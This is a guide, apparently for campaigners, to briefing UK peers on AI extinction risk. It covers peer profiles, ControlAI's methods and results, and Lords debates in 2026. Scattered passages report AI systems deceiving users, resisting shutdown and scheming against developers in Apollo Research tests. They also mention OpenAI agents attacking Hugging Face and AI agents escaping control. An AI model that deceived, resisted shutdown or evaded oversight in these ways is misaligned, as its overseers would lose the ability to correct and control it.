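The register can be a little behind. According to UK Parliament data, one member's interest arose on 11 May 2026, the member registered it on 19 May, and it entered the database on 3 June. Declarations in debate can also differ from month to month. Holmes named Submer Ltd among the organisations he advised in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), but left it out in June. He may have stopped advising the company or thought it irrelevant to the debate, so a campaigner should check the current register before drawing a conclusion.

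### A worked profile: Lord Tarassenko

Tarassenko joined the House on 10 June 2024. He headed Oxford's engineering department from 2014 to 2019 and became the founding president of Reuben College, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Lionel Tarassenko appointed as non-political life peer*. Westminster Brief's *Lord Tarassenko* records that in June 2026 he declared he was a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, and the founder and director of LIO, a healthcare AI company. He is happy for existing regulators to handle specialised medical AI, which may well include his own company's products, so a campaigner should be ready for an opponent to raise this.

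In November 2025 he asked ministers whether Britain should build its own large language model (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so he is hardly against AI development. In February 2026 he asked them for a working group of experts, citing the new International AI Safety Report and its finding that AI was improving faster than expected (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He evidently reads technical reports, so a campaigner should send him one rather than a leaflet.

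He also acts on his views. He proposed a private member's bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, but it was not drawn in the ballot for debating time. He then sought three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, all on the institute's powers.

UK Parliament's *Lord Tarassenko* lists 45 votes by him, while Parallel Parliament's *Lord Tarassenko* lists seven. The lower figure is probably out of date, since that profile still describes Hunt as a minister. Even 45 is low for more than two years, as a single session can have over 200 divisions.

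Westminster Brief's page contains a more serious error. It lists a passage about Thomas Aquinas from the January debate under Tarassenko's name, but the full transcript shows that the Bishop of Hereford said it. A campaigner who credited Tarassenko with the passage would make a bad first impression on him, so it is worth checking quotations in Hansard before using them with a peer.

The profile suggests asking Tarassenko to explain the technology to undecided colleagues and to work on the law behind safety testing. It also suggests not asking him to endorse a moratorium and not assuming he will attend every vote.

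### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to keep meeting peers who already agree. They are easy to find because ControlAI publishes its supporters' names and some mention their support in debates. Another briefing for them wins no new votes, so it's more useful to ask them for introductions to other peers.

The government's published reasons for new peerages are a good source of other names. According to the UK Government's *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026), the Duke of Wellington, a crossbencher, has chaired RUSI's trustees since 2025, and in 2021 he got the government to agree to cuts in river pollution during the passage of an environment bill. He has experience of defence policy and of winning concessions from ministers, but a search of Hansard for "superintelligence" might not find him.

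Relying on one party is risky because parties change their positions when they move between government and opposition. Labour promised binding rules in opposition and has not delivered them in government, while Camrose defended light-touch regulation as a minister and asked for tripwires afterwards. No party is united on AI either. Holmes wants a new law covering the whole economy, whereas his fellow Conservative Lord Harper would accept a short one that left existing regulators in charge. A campaign that knows only Labour peers would also struggle to defeat a Labour government in a vote.

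Campaigners can also wrongly assume that famous peers attend regularly. A well-known scientist or former minister may get a campaign into the newspapers and then miss the vote. Voting records give some indication of attendance, but UK Parliament cautions that a member who doesn't vote may be away on other parliamentary business, or in the House and choosing not to take part. It makes sense to check recent speeches as well, and to include less famous peers who attend every week.

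## Contacting and briefing peers

The most detailed public account of getting peers to meetings about AI risk is in two long posts by Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. She is describing her own work, so her view of how well it went calls for some caution. Her practical advice is easier to trust because she learned much of it from her mistakes.

### Getting a meeting

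García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which helped but was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to parliamentarians she didn't know, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. Andrea Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group he founded wrote to every UK lawmaker.

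A small group can email many peers and still be selective about whom it briefs, because an email takes minutes and a good briefing takes hours. It can research the peers who reply and keep following up with the few it most wants to meet.

The email should probably be short, because a peer without staff will read it personally, possibly on a phone. It needs to include who is writing, the subject and how long the meeting would take (ControlAI's briefings last 45 minutes), and offer a video call as an alternative. The sender can provide the reading list later.

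Most first emails get no answer. García Martínez advises following up "relentlessly" but kindly, because parliamentarians often reply to whichever message is at the top of the inbox when they have a free moment. She reports that nobody has been angry with her and some have thanked her. The lack of complaints is limited evidence that peers don't mind, because she also observes that parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that something wasted their time, and an irritated peer would most likely just delete the email. Three or four polite attempts, each adding something new, seem reasonable for a peer who has no assistant to filter them.

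### What ControlAI says in a briefing

Two members of ControlAI's team attend most meetings. Beforehand, they look up the parliamentarian's past speeches on AI and role in the party. In the meeting, they usually have to explain an unfamiliar danger to someone who knows AI from uses like asking ChatGPT for help with a speech. García Martínez estimated that this roughly described 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025.

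García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. If she opened by making the claim herself, the listener would ask how AI could cause extinction, and she has no authority of her own to fall back on. She hands over the list of signatories, and the parliamentarian often recognises a few names. García Martínez then says that she too was surprised to see the people building the technology on the list, and wondered what was worrying them.

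The explanation that follows is based on a phrase that parliamentarians can repeat to colleagues, "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns its abilities from data, and its developers can't directly see how it works. Companies are also turning these systems into agents that act with little supervision. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when a system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. As evidence, she cites experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, in which models schemed against their developers' intentions.

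She also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a medicine. She argues that if AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should have to meet comparable standards. The argument is valid, so a sceptical peer has to deny either that those standards are sensible or that AI resembles bridges and drugs. The second objection is stronger, because engineers know what load a bridge must bear, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a general-purpose AI system is safe. A campaigner can reply that this is a reason for more caution, but should expect to be asked exactly what a company would have to prove.

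Opening with famous names also has drawbacks. The 2023 statement says that the risk deserves priority, but leaves open how likely extinction is and what governments should do. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti acknowledged that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development, and argued that this would do nothing about the threat. A peer may well ask why the campaign trusts these people about the danger but not about the remedy. It's better to have an answer ready, and a decent one is that they have a commercial interest in the remedy.

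ControlAI also brings polling that it carried out with YouGov, in which 79% of respondents supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. These numbers probably matter less to peers than to MPs. (It is also hard to imagine many people telling a pollster that companies should release products without showing that they are safe.)

Most of the examples in the 2025 post are now old. A briefing today could start with the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Peers may not know about it. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that she "could not believe how far down" she had to scroll to find news of it.

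### What lawmakers ask, and what puts them off

The most common difficulty in briefing peers and staff was that AI had not impressed them. One member of staff told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Concrete examples of alarming AI behaviour helped more than argument did, though she admits they only partly solved the problem.

Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that scientists without that motive give the same warning, that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This addresses the suspicion about motives fairly well, but it doesn't show that the scientists are right, and a peer such as Lord Tarassenko could dispute the science.

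Other objections rested on unstated assumptions. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for". García Martínez recommends asking questions until the person states such a belief, and then asking whether boards always prevent harm. Other parliamentarians thought that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. She explains that the system only has to work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best one for its goals.

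A few were defeatist. They asked how governments could manage something this powerful if they can't even get videos of suicides off the internet. She agrees that governments can't, and says this is why rules have to come before the technology. Her argument is stronger for a system that nobody has built than for the ones already in use.

Small things can also spoil a meeting. García Martínez once took notes so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy. Another time, an MP offered to fetch coffee, and she declined because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. Her colleague accepted and told her afterwards that people who can't spare five minutes look like salespeople, so she now accepts such offers.

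In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that staff and MPs had warned her nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. About half of those ControlAI briefed didn't sign. ControlAI never tried a milder statement alongside this one, so it can't tell how many people the word put off.

### The request and the follow-up

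Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since mentioned the next step earlier in the conversation. ControlAI usually asks parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement, and hopes that those who do will speak publicly and then act in Parliament.

A signature is a good first request for a peer because it is specific and takes little effort. A peer who favours safety testing but rejects talk of extinction would probably refuse to sign, but might table a question about the AI Security Institute's powers instead. In a related point about policy design, García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and to give way on the rest. She compares this to not losing planning permission over "a particular windowsill".

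At the end of each meeting she tries to ask which colleague might also be interested, and asks to be introduced if she can't reach that person herself. This is especially useful in the Lords, where a message from another peer stands out more than a stranger's fourth email.

The campaign seems to have spent much less time on follow-up meetings than on introductions. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held just over 150 meetings, of which 140 were introductions and little more than ten were follow-ups. She and her colleagues no doubt kept in touch by email and at events, but a peer who is going to move an amendment needs more than one conversation about it.

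### Counting meetings and signatures

ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters, according to a comparison of British campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community. Of the supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

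ControlAI puts its success rate at about 48.5%, up from one in three in May 2025. This leaves out supporters who signed by email without a meeting or before their meeting started. Including them gives 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings, or just under 78%, which overstates the chance that a briefing wins a signature.

The gap between 78% and 48.5% matters for anyone who wants to copy the method. If 160 meetings persuaded 48.5% of those present, they produced about 78 signatures, and about 47 supporters must have signed for other reasons. According to the comparison, constituents sent more than 10,000 emails, which won only five to ten of these supporters. The others may have followed a colleague's example or replied to a message. Briefings are evidently useful, but asking people who have never had one seems to work surprisingly often.

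Nobody has published a success rate for each House. García Martínez says that 42% of her 140 first briefings were with MPs, 35% with peers and 22% with members of the devolved legislatures. Fourteen of the 140 were with staff alone. ControlAI's list of supporters in mid-May 2026 named 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members, slightly fewer than the official total, perhaps because some supporters prefer not to appear.

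| Legislature | First briefings to February 2026 (approximate) | Named supporters, May 2026 | Supporters as a share of briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| Lords | 49 | 44 | 90% |
| Devolved legislatures | 31 | 32 | over 100% |

Peers appear easier to persuade than MPs in this table, but the column can't be read as a success rate. The dates of the briefings and signatures don't match, and people who signed without a meeting inflate every row by an unknown amount. In the last row, more people signed than were briefed.

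As a share of each House, however, support is lower in the Lords. Around 46 or 47 supporters in each House is about 7% of the 650 MPs and 6% of the Lords, based on the nearest available figure of 775 eligible members in June 2026. Four of the 44 peers on the list are the hereditary members who appear to have lost their seats a week before the count. Without them, the named supporters make up about 5% of the House.

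These shares don't show that peers are harder to win over either, because the number of peers and MPs who received an email or refused a meeting is unknown. If ControlAI did write to all of them, about 9% of MPs and 6% of peers had accepted a first briefing by February 2026, so peers were harder to meet. If it wrote to fewer peers, they may have been easier to meet. MPs also faced pressure that peers did not, from constituents who wrote to them through ControlAI's email tool.

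García Martínez says growth sped up once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, as colleagues began to make introductions. The published counts for 2025 fit this account. A third of 70 lawmakers in May would be about two dozen supporters. The total passed 100 in the second week of December (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*), a gain of about 11 a month since May. Growth then slowed, and the next 25 supporters took almost five months to add. Ahmed still gave the figure as more than 125 at the end of July, as did ControlAI's website in August.

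The campaign may have run through the people who were easiest to persuade, or its few staff may have turned to debates and amendments. A group that expects support to keep spreading by itself should note the slowdown in any case. (ControlAI's larger figure of more than 400 lawmakers briefed, also from August, covers the United States, Canada and Germany as well as the UK.)

### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

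lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether its 125 supporters in 16 months is impressive. The comparison covered how many people each campaign had signed up, how long this took, how many staff worked on it, and what advantages the campaign started with. Six campaigns recruited parliamentarians. The other two recruited local councillors and voters, so their numbers are hard to compare. The table shows the parliamentary campaigns, with yearly rates calculated from lgonza's figures.

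| Campaign | Signed up | Period | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
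| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Results UK, international development | 375 or more | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 or more at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |

According to the comparison, ControlAI was among the fastest of these campaigns and used its staff unusually well. It also started with fewer advantages than the others, with no founders inside Parliament, no famous early backers and no established organisation behind it. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman and won over Boris Johnson within ten days.

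ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, while the other campaigns in the table counted people at Westminster. ControlAI gained 93 supporters at Westminster, which is about 70 a year, or 23 a year for each of its roughly three parliamentary staff. That is still faster than Zero Hour, probably its closest counterpart, but no longer clearly more per staff member. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez held her first briefings, makes the period 20 months and lowers each of ControlAI's rates by a fifth. ControlAI gained the support of about 35 MPs a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge.

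The campaigns also asked for different things. MPs supported The Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a formal statement that the Commons almost never debates. Members of the Conservative Environment Network joined a caucus with broad principles. ControlAI's statement is more controversial than either, according to the comparison, but vaguer than Zero Hour's request to back a particular bill. A peer also risks less than an MP by signing ControlAI's statement.

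ControlAI had some favourable public opinion to draw on, given the YouGov results, and could also point to Labour's manifesto promise. But few lawmakers had spoken about extinction from AI before 2025, so it seems to have been raising an unfamiliar subject.

Torchbearer Community, which produced the comparison, collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI also supplied data and commented on the draft. Torchbearer discloses these ties and invites criticism. It recommends giving ControlAI more money, but the comparison is weak support for that because it can't show how many of the 125 would have spoken up anyway. It's reasonable to accept the narrower finding, that a handful of people with no contacts signed up lawmakers quickly, and to wait for someone less involved to judge the rest.

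The two campaigns in the table that got most of what they wanted also had a large public following. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for The Big Ask, and a climate bill was in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI had 125 signatures and no government bill about 18 months into its campaign.

### The rules on lobbying

Anyone may write to a peer, meet one and offer a draft amendment. Most of the rules apply to the peer. The House of Lords Code of Conduct bars members from accepting payment or other reward for using their parliamentary influence, and from selling advice on how to influence Parliament. They must also register their interests and declare relevant ones when they speak in the House or approach ministers. An independent commissioner investigates complaints, and the House can suspend a member who breaks the rules.

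A campaign can give a peer free research and a well-drafted clause, but it must not offer a fee for tabling the clause. Hiring a sitting peer as a paid adviser and then asking for help in the chamber would also be unwise, even if the peer sincerely agrees with the cause. Travel and hospitality, other than something as minor as a cup of coffee, can count as registrable benefits, so it's best to tell the peer what they cost.

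The statutory register of lobbyists, which Parliament created in 2014, covers only consultant lobbyists, meaning firms that contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. An organisation that speaks for itself doesn't have to register, and neither does anyone who contacts only backbench peers. ControlAI does its own lobbying and has no registered consultants. If it hired a firm to approach a minister, the firm would have to name it as a client.

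The same gap hides most of the industry's lobbying. The comparison by lgonza found 12 AI organisations with registered consultants, some using several firms, but the register leaves out their in-house teams. Ministers' published diaries show that 314 of the technology department's 350 meetings about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025 were with industry. Peers who aren't ministers publish no such diaries, so nobody can say whether they hear from companies in the same proportion. García Martínez says several parliamentarians, especially MPs, told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

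The Commons sets separate rules for all-party parliamentary groups, which have no official power. An outside organisation may run a group's office, but the group must publish who does so and register substantial financial help, and foreign governments may not pay for the office. Results UK works largely through such groups. Speaking at a meeting of the existing group on AI, which Lord Clement-Jones co-chairs, is much less work for a new campaign than founding another group. Both Houses revise their rules from time to time, so campaigners should read the current versions before offering anyone more than a briefing.

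### How a briefing campaign fails

Many campaigns stall after collecting names. The comparison attributes 20 public statements about extinction risk to ControlAI's briefings, so at most about one supporter in six had made one. Some peers have done far more than sign. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt urged Britain to lead an international pause. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment for a "kill switch". But Clement-Jones had worked on AI policy for years before ControlAI existed, so his signature probably mostly reflects an interest he already had. A better measure of a briefing would be what a peer with no record on AI did in the following six months.

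Ministers can also ignore a long list of supporters. When the campaign passed 100, the technology department replied that AI was "already regulated", according to the Christian charity CARE. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department also made no concessions in response to a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers in September 2026.

Overstating the risk is harmful because a peer who repeats a claim in the chamber will have to defend it. ControlAI states flatly on its website that no method exists to control a superintelligent system and that one could arrive before 2030. The House of Lords Library, whose briefings peers trust, says more cautiously that experts have identified theoretical ways to lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain. A campaigner who says the same, and then argues that the possibility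 of catastrophe still justifies regulation, gives the peer a position they can defend when a minister replies.

The campaign has to be just as careful about what its supporters have agreed to. ControlAI says on its homepage that it can prevent extinction by prohibiting superintelligence, and further down that more than 125 UK lawmakers support its campaign. The statement they signed doesn't call for a ban, but a hurried reader would conclude that they all want one, and some may be unhappy to be counted as supporting it. García Martínez herself warns against changing the message to suit the audience.

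A campaign can also depend on too few people. García Martínez took part in over 150 meetings by February 2026, and ControlAI had held just over 160 by May, so most of these relationships began with her. If she left, her colleagues would know some supporters from joint meetings but might struggle to maintain the other relationships. ControlAI also drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), and advised on amendments and debates. The movement in Parliament therefore owes a great deal to one small office, though it looks broad from outside.

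Opponents are likely to ask who pays for that office. City AM names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of ControlAI's backers but doesn't report how much he gives. This doesn't prove that ControlAI depends on him, but a peer will want to hear about the funding from the campaigner before reading about it in a newspaper.

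## Getting AI risk debated in the Lords

A peer can make a minister talk about AI risk in public without the government's permission. The House sets aside time for questions and debates on subjects its members choose, and a minister has to reply. These questions and debates do not change the law, but campaigners use them to find out what the government thinks and to put their case to peers who have not replied to them.

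### The routes open to a single peer

| Route | How a peer gets it | Length | What the government has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Tables it, with no need for a slot | No debate | Reply in writing, normally within ten working days |
| Oral question | Wins one of the few slots each day (a ballot decides the topical ones) | About 10 minutes | Answer, then take follow-up questions from any peer |
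| Question for short debate | Tables it and waits for the whips to arrange a slot | Usually an hour | Reply at the end |
| Longer debate | Wins a ballot, or uses a day set aside for a party or the crossbenchers | Often two to three hours | Reply at the end |
| Committee inquiry | Proposes a subject to the Liaison Committee, which recommends new inquiries | Often about a year | Reply to the report in writing, normally within two months |

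A written question takes a peer a few minutes and attracts little attention, so it works best for getting facts, such as how many models the AI Security Institute tested before their release. Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, tabled one on 5 October 2026 asking whether the House would try out a regular question session on AI, given how fast the technology was developing. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede replied nine days later that the committee in charge of procedure had no plans for one, because peers could already raise fast-moving issues in other ways. He added that the committee was open to proposals.

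An oral question gets a minister to answer in person. On 17 November 2025 peers had 40 minutes for four questions, one of them about AI legislation, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin 17 November 2025* (2025). The minister knows the opening question in advance and can read out a prepared answer, but has to guess what other peers will ask next. A campaigner should therefore brief several peers, including some who will only ask a follow-up.

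If something urgent happens, a peer can ask the Lord Speaker to allow a private notice question. Ministers may also repeat in the Lords their answer to an urgent question from the Commons. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that an urgent question about the closure of the science and technology department put the new government under pressure to explain its plans for AI.

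A question for short debate lasts an hour and ends without a vote. Any peer can sign up to speak. For a debate on 8 January 2026, the Lords Whips closed the list at 5pm two days before, so a campaigner had to have speakers ready by then. The speakers share the hour, so each gets very little time when the subject is popular. On 29 January, when the limit was four minutes, Lord Tarassenko said it would take "a superhuman effort" to give an intelligent speech on superintelligence.

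In a longer debate, a peer usually moves that the House "take note" of a subject. According to Parallel Parliament, the Archbishop of Canterbury moved such a motion on Friday 5 June 2026, about what AI is doing to human relationships and society. In Westminster Brief's transcript, the Archbishop begins by thanking "the usual channels", the party whips who arrange the timetable between them. Ministers can't veto a subject just because they dislike it, but the government's whips have some say over when it is debated.

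A committee inquiry is the slowest route and the hardest to get, because the House starts only a few special inquiries a year. The permanent committees choose their own subjects, so a campaigner can also suggest a subject to a committee member. The advantage of an inquiry over a debate is that witnesses have to answer detailed questions and the government has to respond to each recommendation in writing.

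### How the subject reached the Lords

Lord Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI that sat in 2017 and 2018. It thought general AI legislation would be premature, and much of its report dealt with ethics, jobs and data. He told the House in January 2026 that the committee had also recommended following the example of the Warnock committee on embryo research, and that "sadly" nobody had done so.

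Another special committee examined AI in weapons and told the government to proceed with caution, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords Media Notices* (2023). The Communications and Digital Committee then studied large language models and became the first of the three to say much about existential risk. It reported in February 2024, but the House didn't debate the report until November, as UK Parliament's *What's on in the Lords 18-22 November* (2024) shows. A general election came in between, but AI changes a lot in nine months, and some of the committee's evidence was over a year old by the time of the debate.

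After Labour came to power, peers began asking about its promised bill. During the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond asked whether it was "over time" for legislation, according to his website. On 17 November he asked when the government would publish its consultation and introduce a bill. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that she could not confirm the timing of any bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) counts ten speakers in that exchange.

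### Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who still had his seat at the time, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". In his question, he quoted a warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Peers debated the question in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and doesn't hold votes. Twelve peers spoke besides the minister, according to Parallel Parliament. Six were Conservatives, two were crossbenchers, and Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the non-affiliated peers had one speaker each.

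Quoting McCallum, the head of MI5, was a good choice because a minister can hardly dismiss him as an alarmist. But he had been more careful than the quotation suggests. The House of Lords Library noted in its briefing for the debate that he had also said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". Fairfax, who thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, went on to recommend *Ex Machina*, a film in which an AI stops people from switching it off.

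He asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

The best argument on his side was about who should make the decisions. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying it would be a failure if companies alone decided how to build these systems. Baroness Browning, a Conservative, recalled that Parliament had learned about the harms of the internet far too late, and thought Parliament was already behind on AI. A peer who thinks extinction unlikely could accept both points.

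Nobody argued against safeguards, but most speakers did not address the ban. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that businesses had to prepare for possibly heavy-handed rules without knowing whether they would be introduced. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle described a power cut that had hit 45,000 households in Berlin and warned against depending on AI, which needs electricity and good data. These concerns are reasonable, but they gave the minister many points to answer besides Fairfax's requests.

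Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most regulation should apply at the point where people use AI. He pointed out that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping AI controllable. He accepted that some experts think artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. He did not take up any of Fairfax's three requests or mention extinction.

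He did, however, mention that American companies provide most of today's frontier models. This is a problem for Fairfax's second request, because a ban in Britain alone would leave those companies free to carry on at home. (It would matter to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.)

Leong was more forthcoming when peers interrupted him. Clement-Jones asked whether regulating the use of AI gave "a free pass" to the developers of general systems. Leong answered that the government was still working out at what level to regulate. When Baroness Kidron pressed him again, he said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. According to the Library, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had already told a Commons committee much the same five weeks earlier.

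### Lord Hunt's debate on 29 January 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament's transcript shows ten speakers besides the minister: two each from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the crossbenches, plus a bishop and a non-affiliated peer. This was a better mix than Fairfax had, because a Labour minister can treat criticism from six Conservatives as ordinary opposition.

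Hunt argued that each AI company feels compelled to speed up because its competitors are. If he is right, companies are unlikely to slow down by themselves, and governments would have to step in. He thought even rival powers could agree on this because none of them wants to lose control of its own military systems. He cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as examples of agreements reached in difficult times.

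Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cited estimates of a 5% to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe and said that aviation would not tolerate even 1%. The comparison is effective, but the AI figures are experts' guesses, whereas engineers can base theirs on thousands of flights. The Bishop of Hereford and the non-affiliated peer Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee also supported a moratorium.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She wanted Britain to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report how they used AI. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, asked the government to confirm that it would not suppress the technology. He also doubted that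 Ofcom, the communications regulator, could take on superintelligence when it was already struggling with online safety.

Neville-Jones's objection may no longer apply under a new US president, but Tarassenko and Lord Markham's objection that nobody could enforce a moratorium would remain. Hunt's examples don't really resolve it, since inspectors can count missiles and examine chemical plants, but countries have no agreed way to check how capable each other's AI models are. Lord Goldsmith's point about monitoring chips and data centres would have been a partial answer, but he didn't speak on 29 January. Speakers had four minutes each, and several used part of that time to quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rather than address the main objection. Campaigners would do well to agree beforehand who will deal with it.

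Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as another precedent. He told the House that every country had signed it within two years, although the last countries didn't ratify it until 2009. The minister didn't correct him, but a better-prepared opponent could have.

Baroness Lloyd told peers that the government was ready to take further action on AI but that she could not speculate about legislation. She repeated Leong's figures on model testing and alignment research, and added that the AI Security Institute now coordinated a network of ten countries that study how to evaluate advanced AI. She concluded that being a global leader in developing and using AI would keep Britain "safest of all". She never used the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence", as the blogger lovkush noted in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*. She did not answer Hunt's question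 directly, though her answer is easy to infer.

### What changed in government policy

Little changed in the months after the debates. Peers had raised advanced AI five times in under four weeks, including in an oral question on 22 January about Britain's preparedness for AI, another by Hunt on 26 January and a third by Baroness Berger on 3 February. Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it might affect the country. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He had already said something similar about artificial general intelligence on 8 January.

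In the same exchange, he said the government would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records. When peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, the minister referred them to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief. In September the government said openly that a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach, Stan reports.

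Ministers began to talk differently about AI in the autumn. In January, Lloyd had told Hunt that people still disagreed about whether superintelligence was achievable. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a press conference that "we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*. That month the government announced a set of measures against AI risks and sought new powers over AI companies in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that the Budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million. The prime minister called for international guardrails on 30 November.

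There is little evidence that the January debates caused Andy Burnham's warning to MPs. He explained the warning by reading from the AI Security Institute's letter, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Prime Minister's Office says he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend.

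A new prime minister, the escapes of AI agents over the summer and a cyberattack on a government department seem enough to explain the change. The debates may have helped a little by making officials prepare answers about loss of control, but that would be very hard to prove.

The government also hasn't done what Fairfax and Hunt asked. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact is the closest it has come, but the compact would set conditions for developing AI, while the two peers wanted to stop the development of superintelligence. The compact also faces the difficulty Neville-Jones described. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

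### The human rights report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the MP behind the Commons bill to ban superintelligence, but the committee was mostly concerned with harms that have already begun. The report covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

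The committee called for an AI bill that would put heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses. It also wanted a single regulator with the power to enforce the rules, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

Campaigners worried about extinction can use the committee's findings that current law focuses more on the users of AI than on its designers, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release. Both findings count against the approach Leong defended in January. The committee's proposed prohibitions concern uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, so it would be wrong to tell a peer that the committee endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

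The government responded about a week after its two-month deadline and relied on existing regulators, much as Leong had ten months earlier. The committee had better luck with the press, because its report came out two days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and LBC covered the two together.

Peers continued to debate AI that autumn, but much of the debate moved to amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, where they could vote as well as ask ministers for their views.

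### Judging what a debate achieved

The most obvious gain from a debate is a ministerial statement on the public record, which campaigners can later quote back to the government. For example, Leong's remark that AI might exceed human capabilities by 2030 makes it harder for other ministers to call the subject science fiction.

But a statement is only a gain if it contains something new. In December 2025, before either debate, Narayan told an MP in a written answer that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Neither January reply went much further. Campaigners should note the government's latest position before a debate and compare the minister's reply with it to see whether the government has said anything new.

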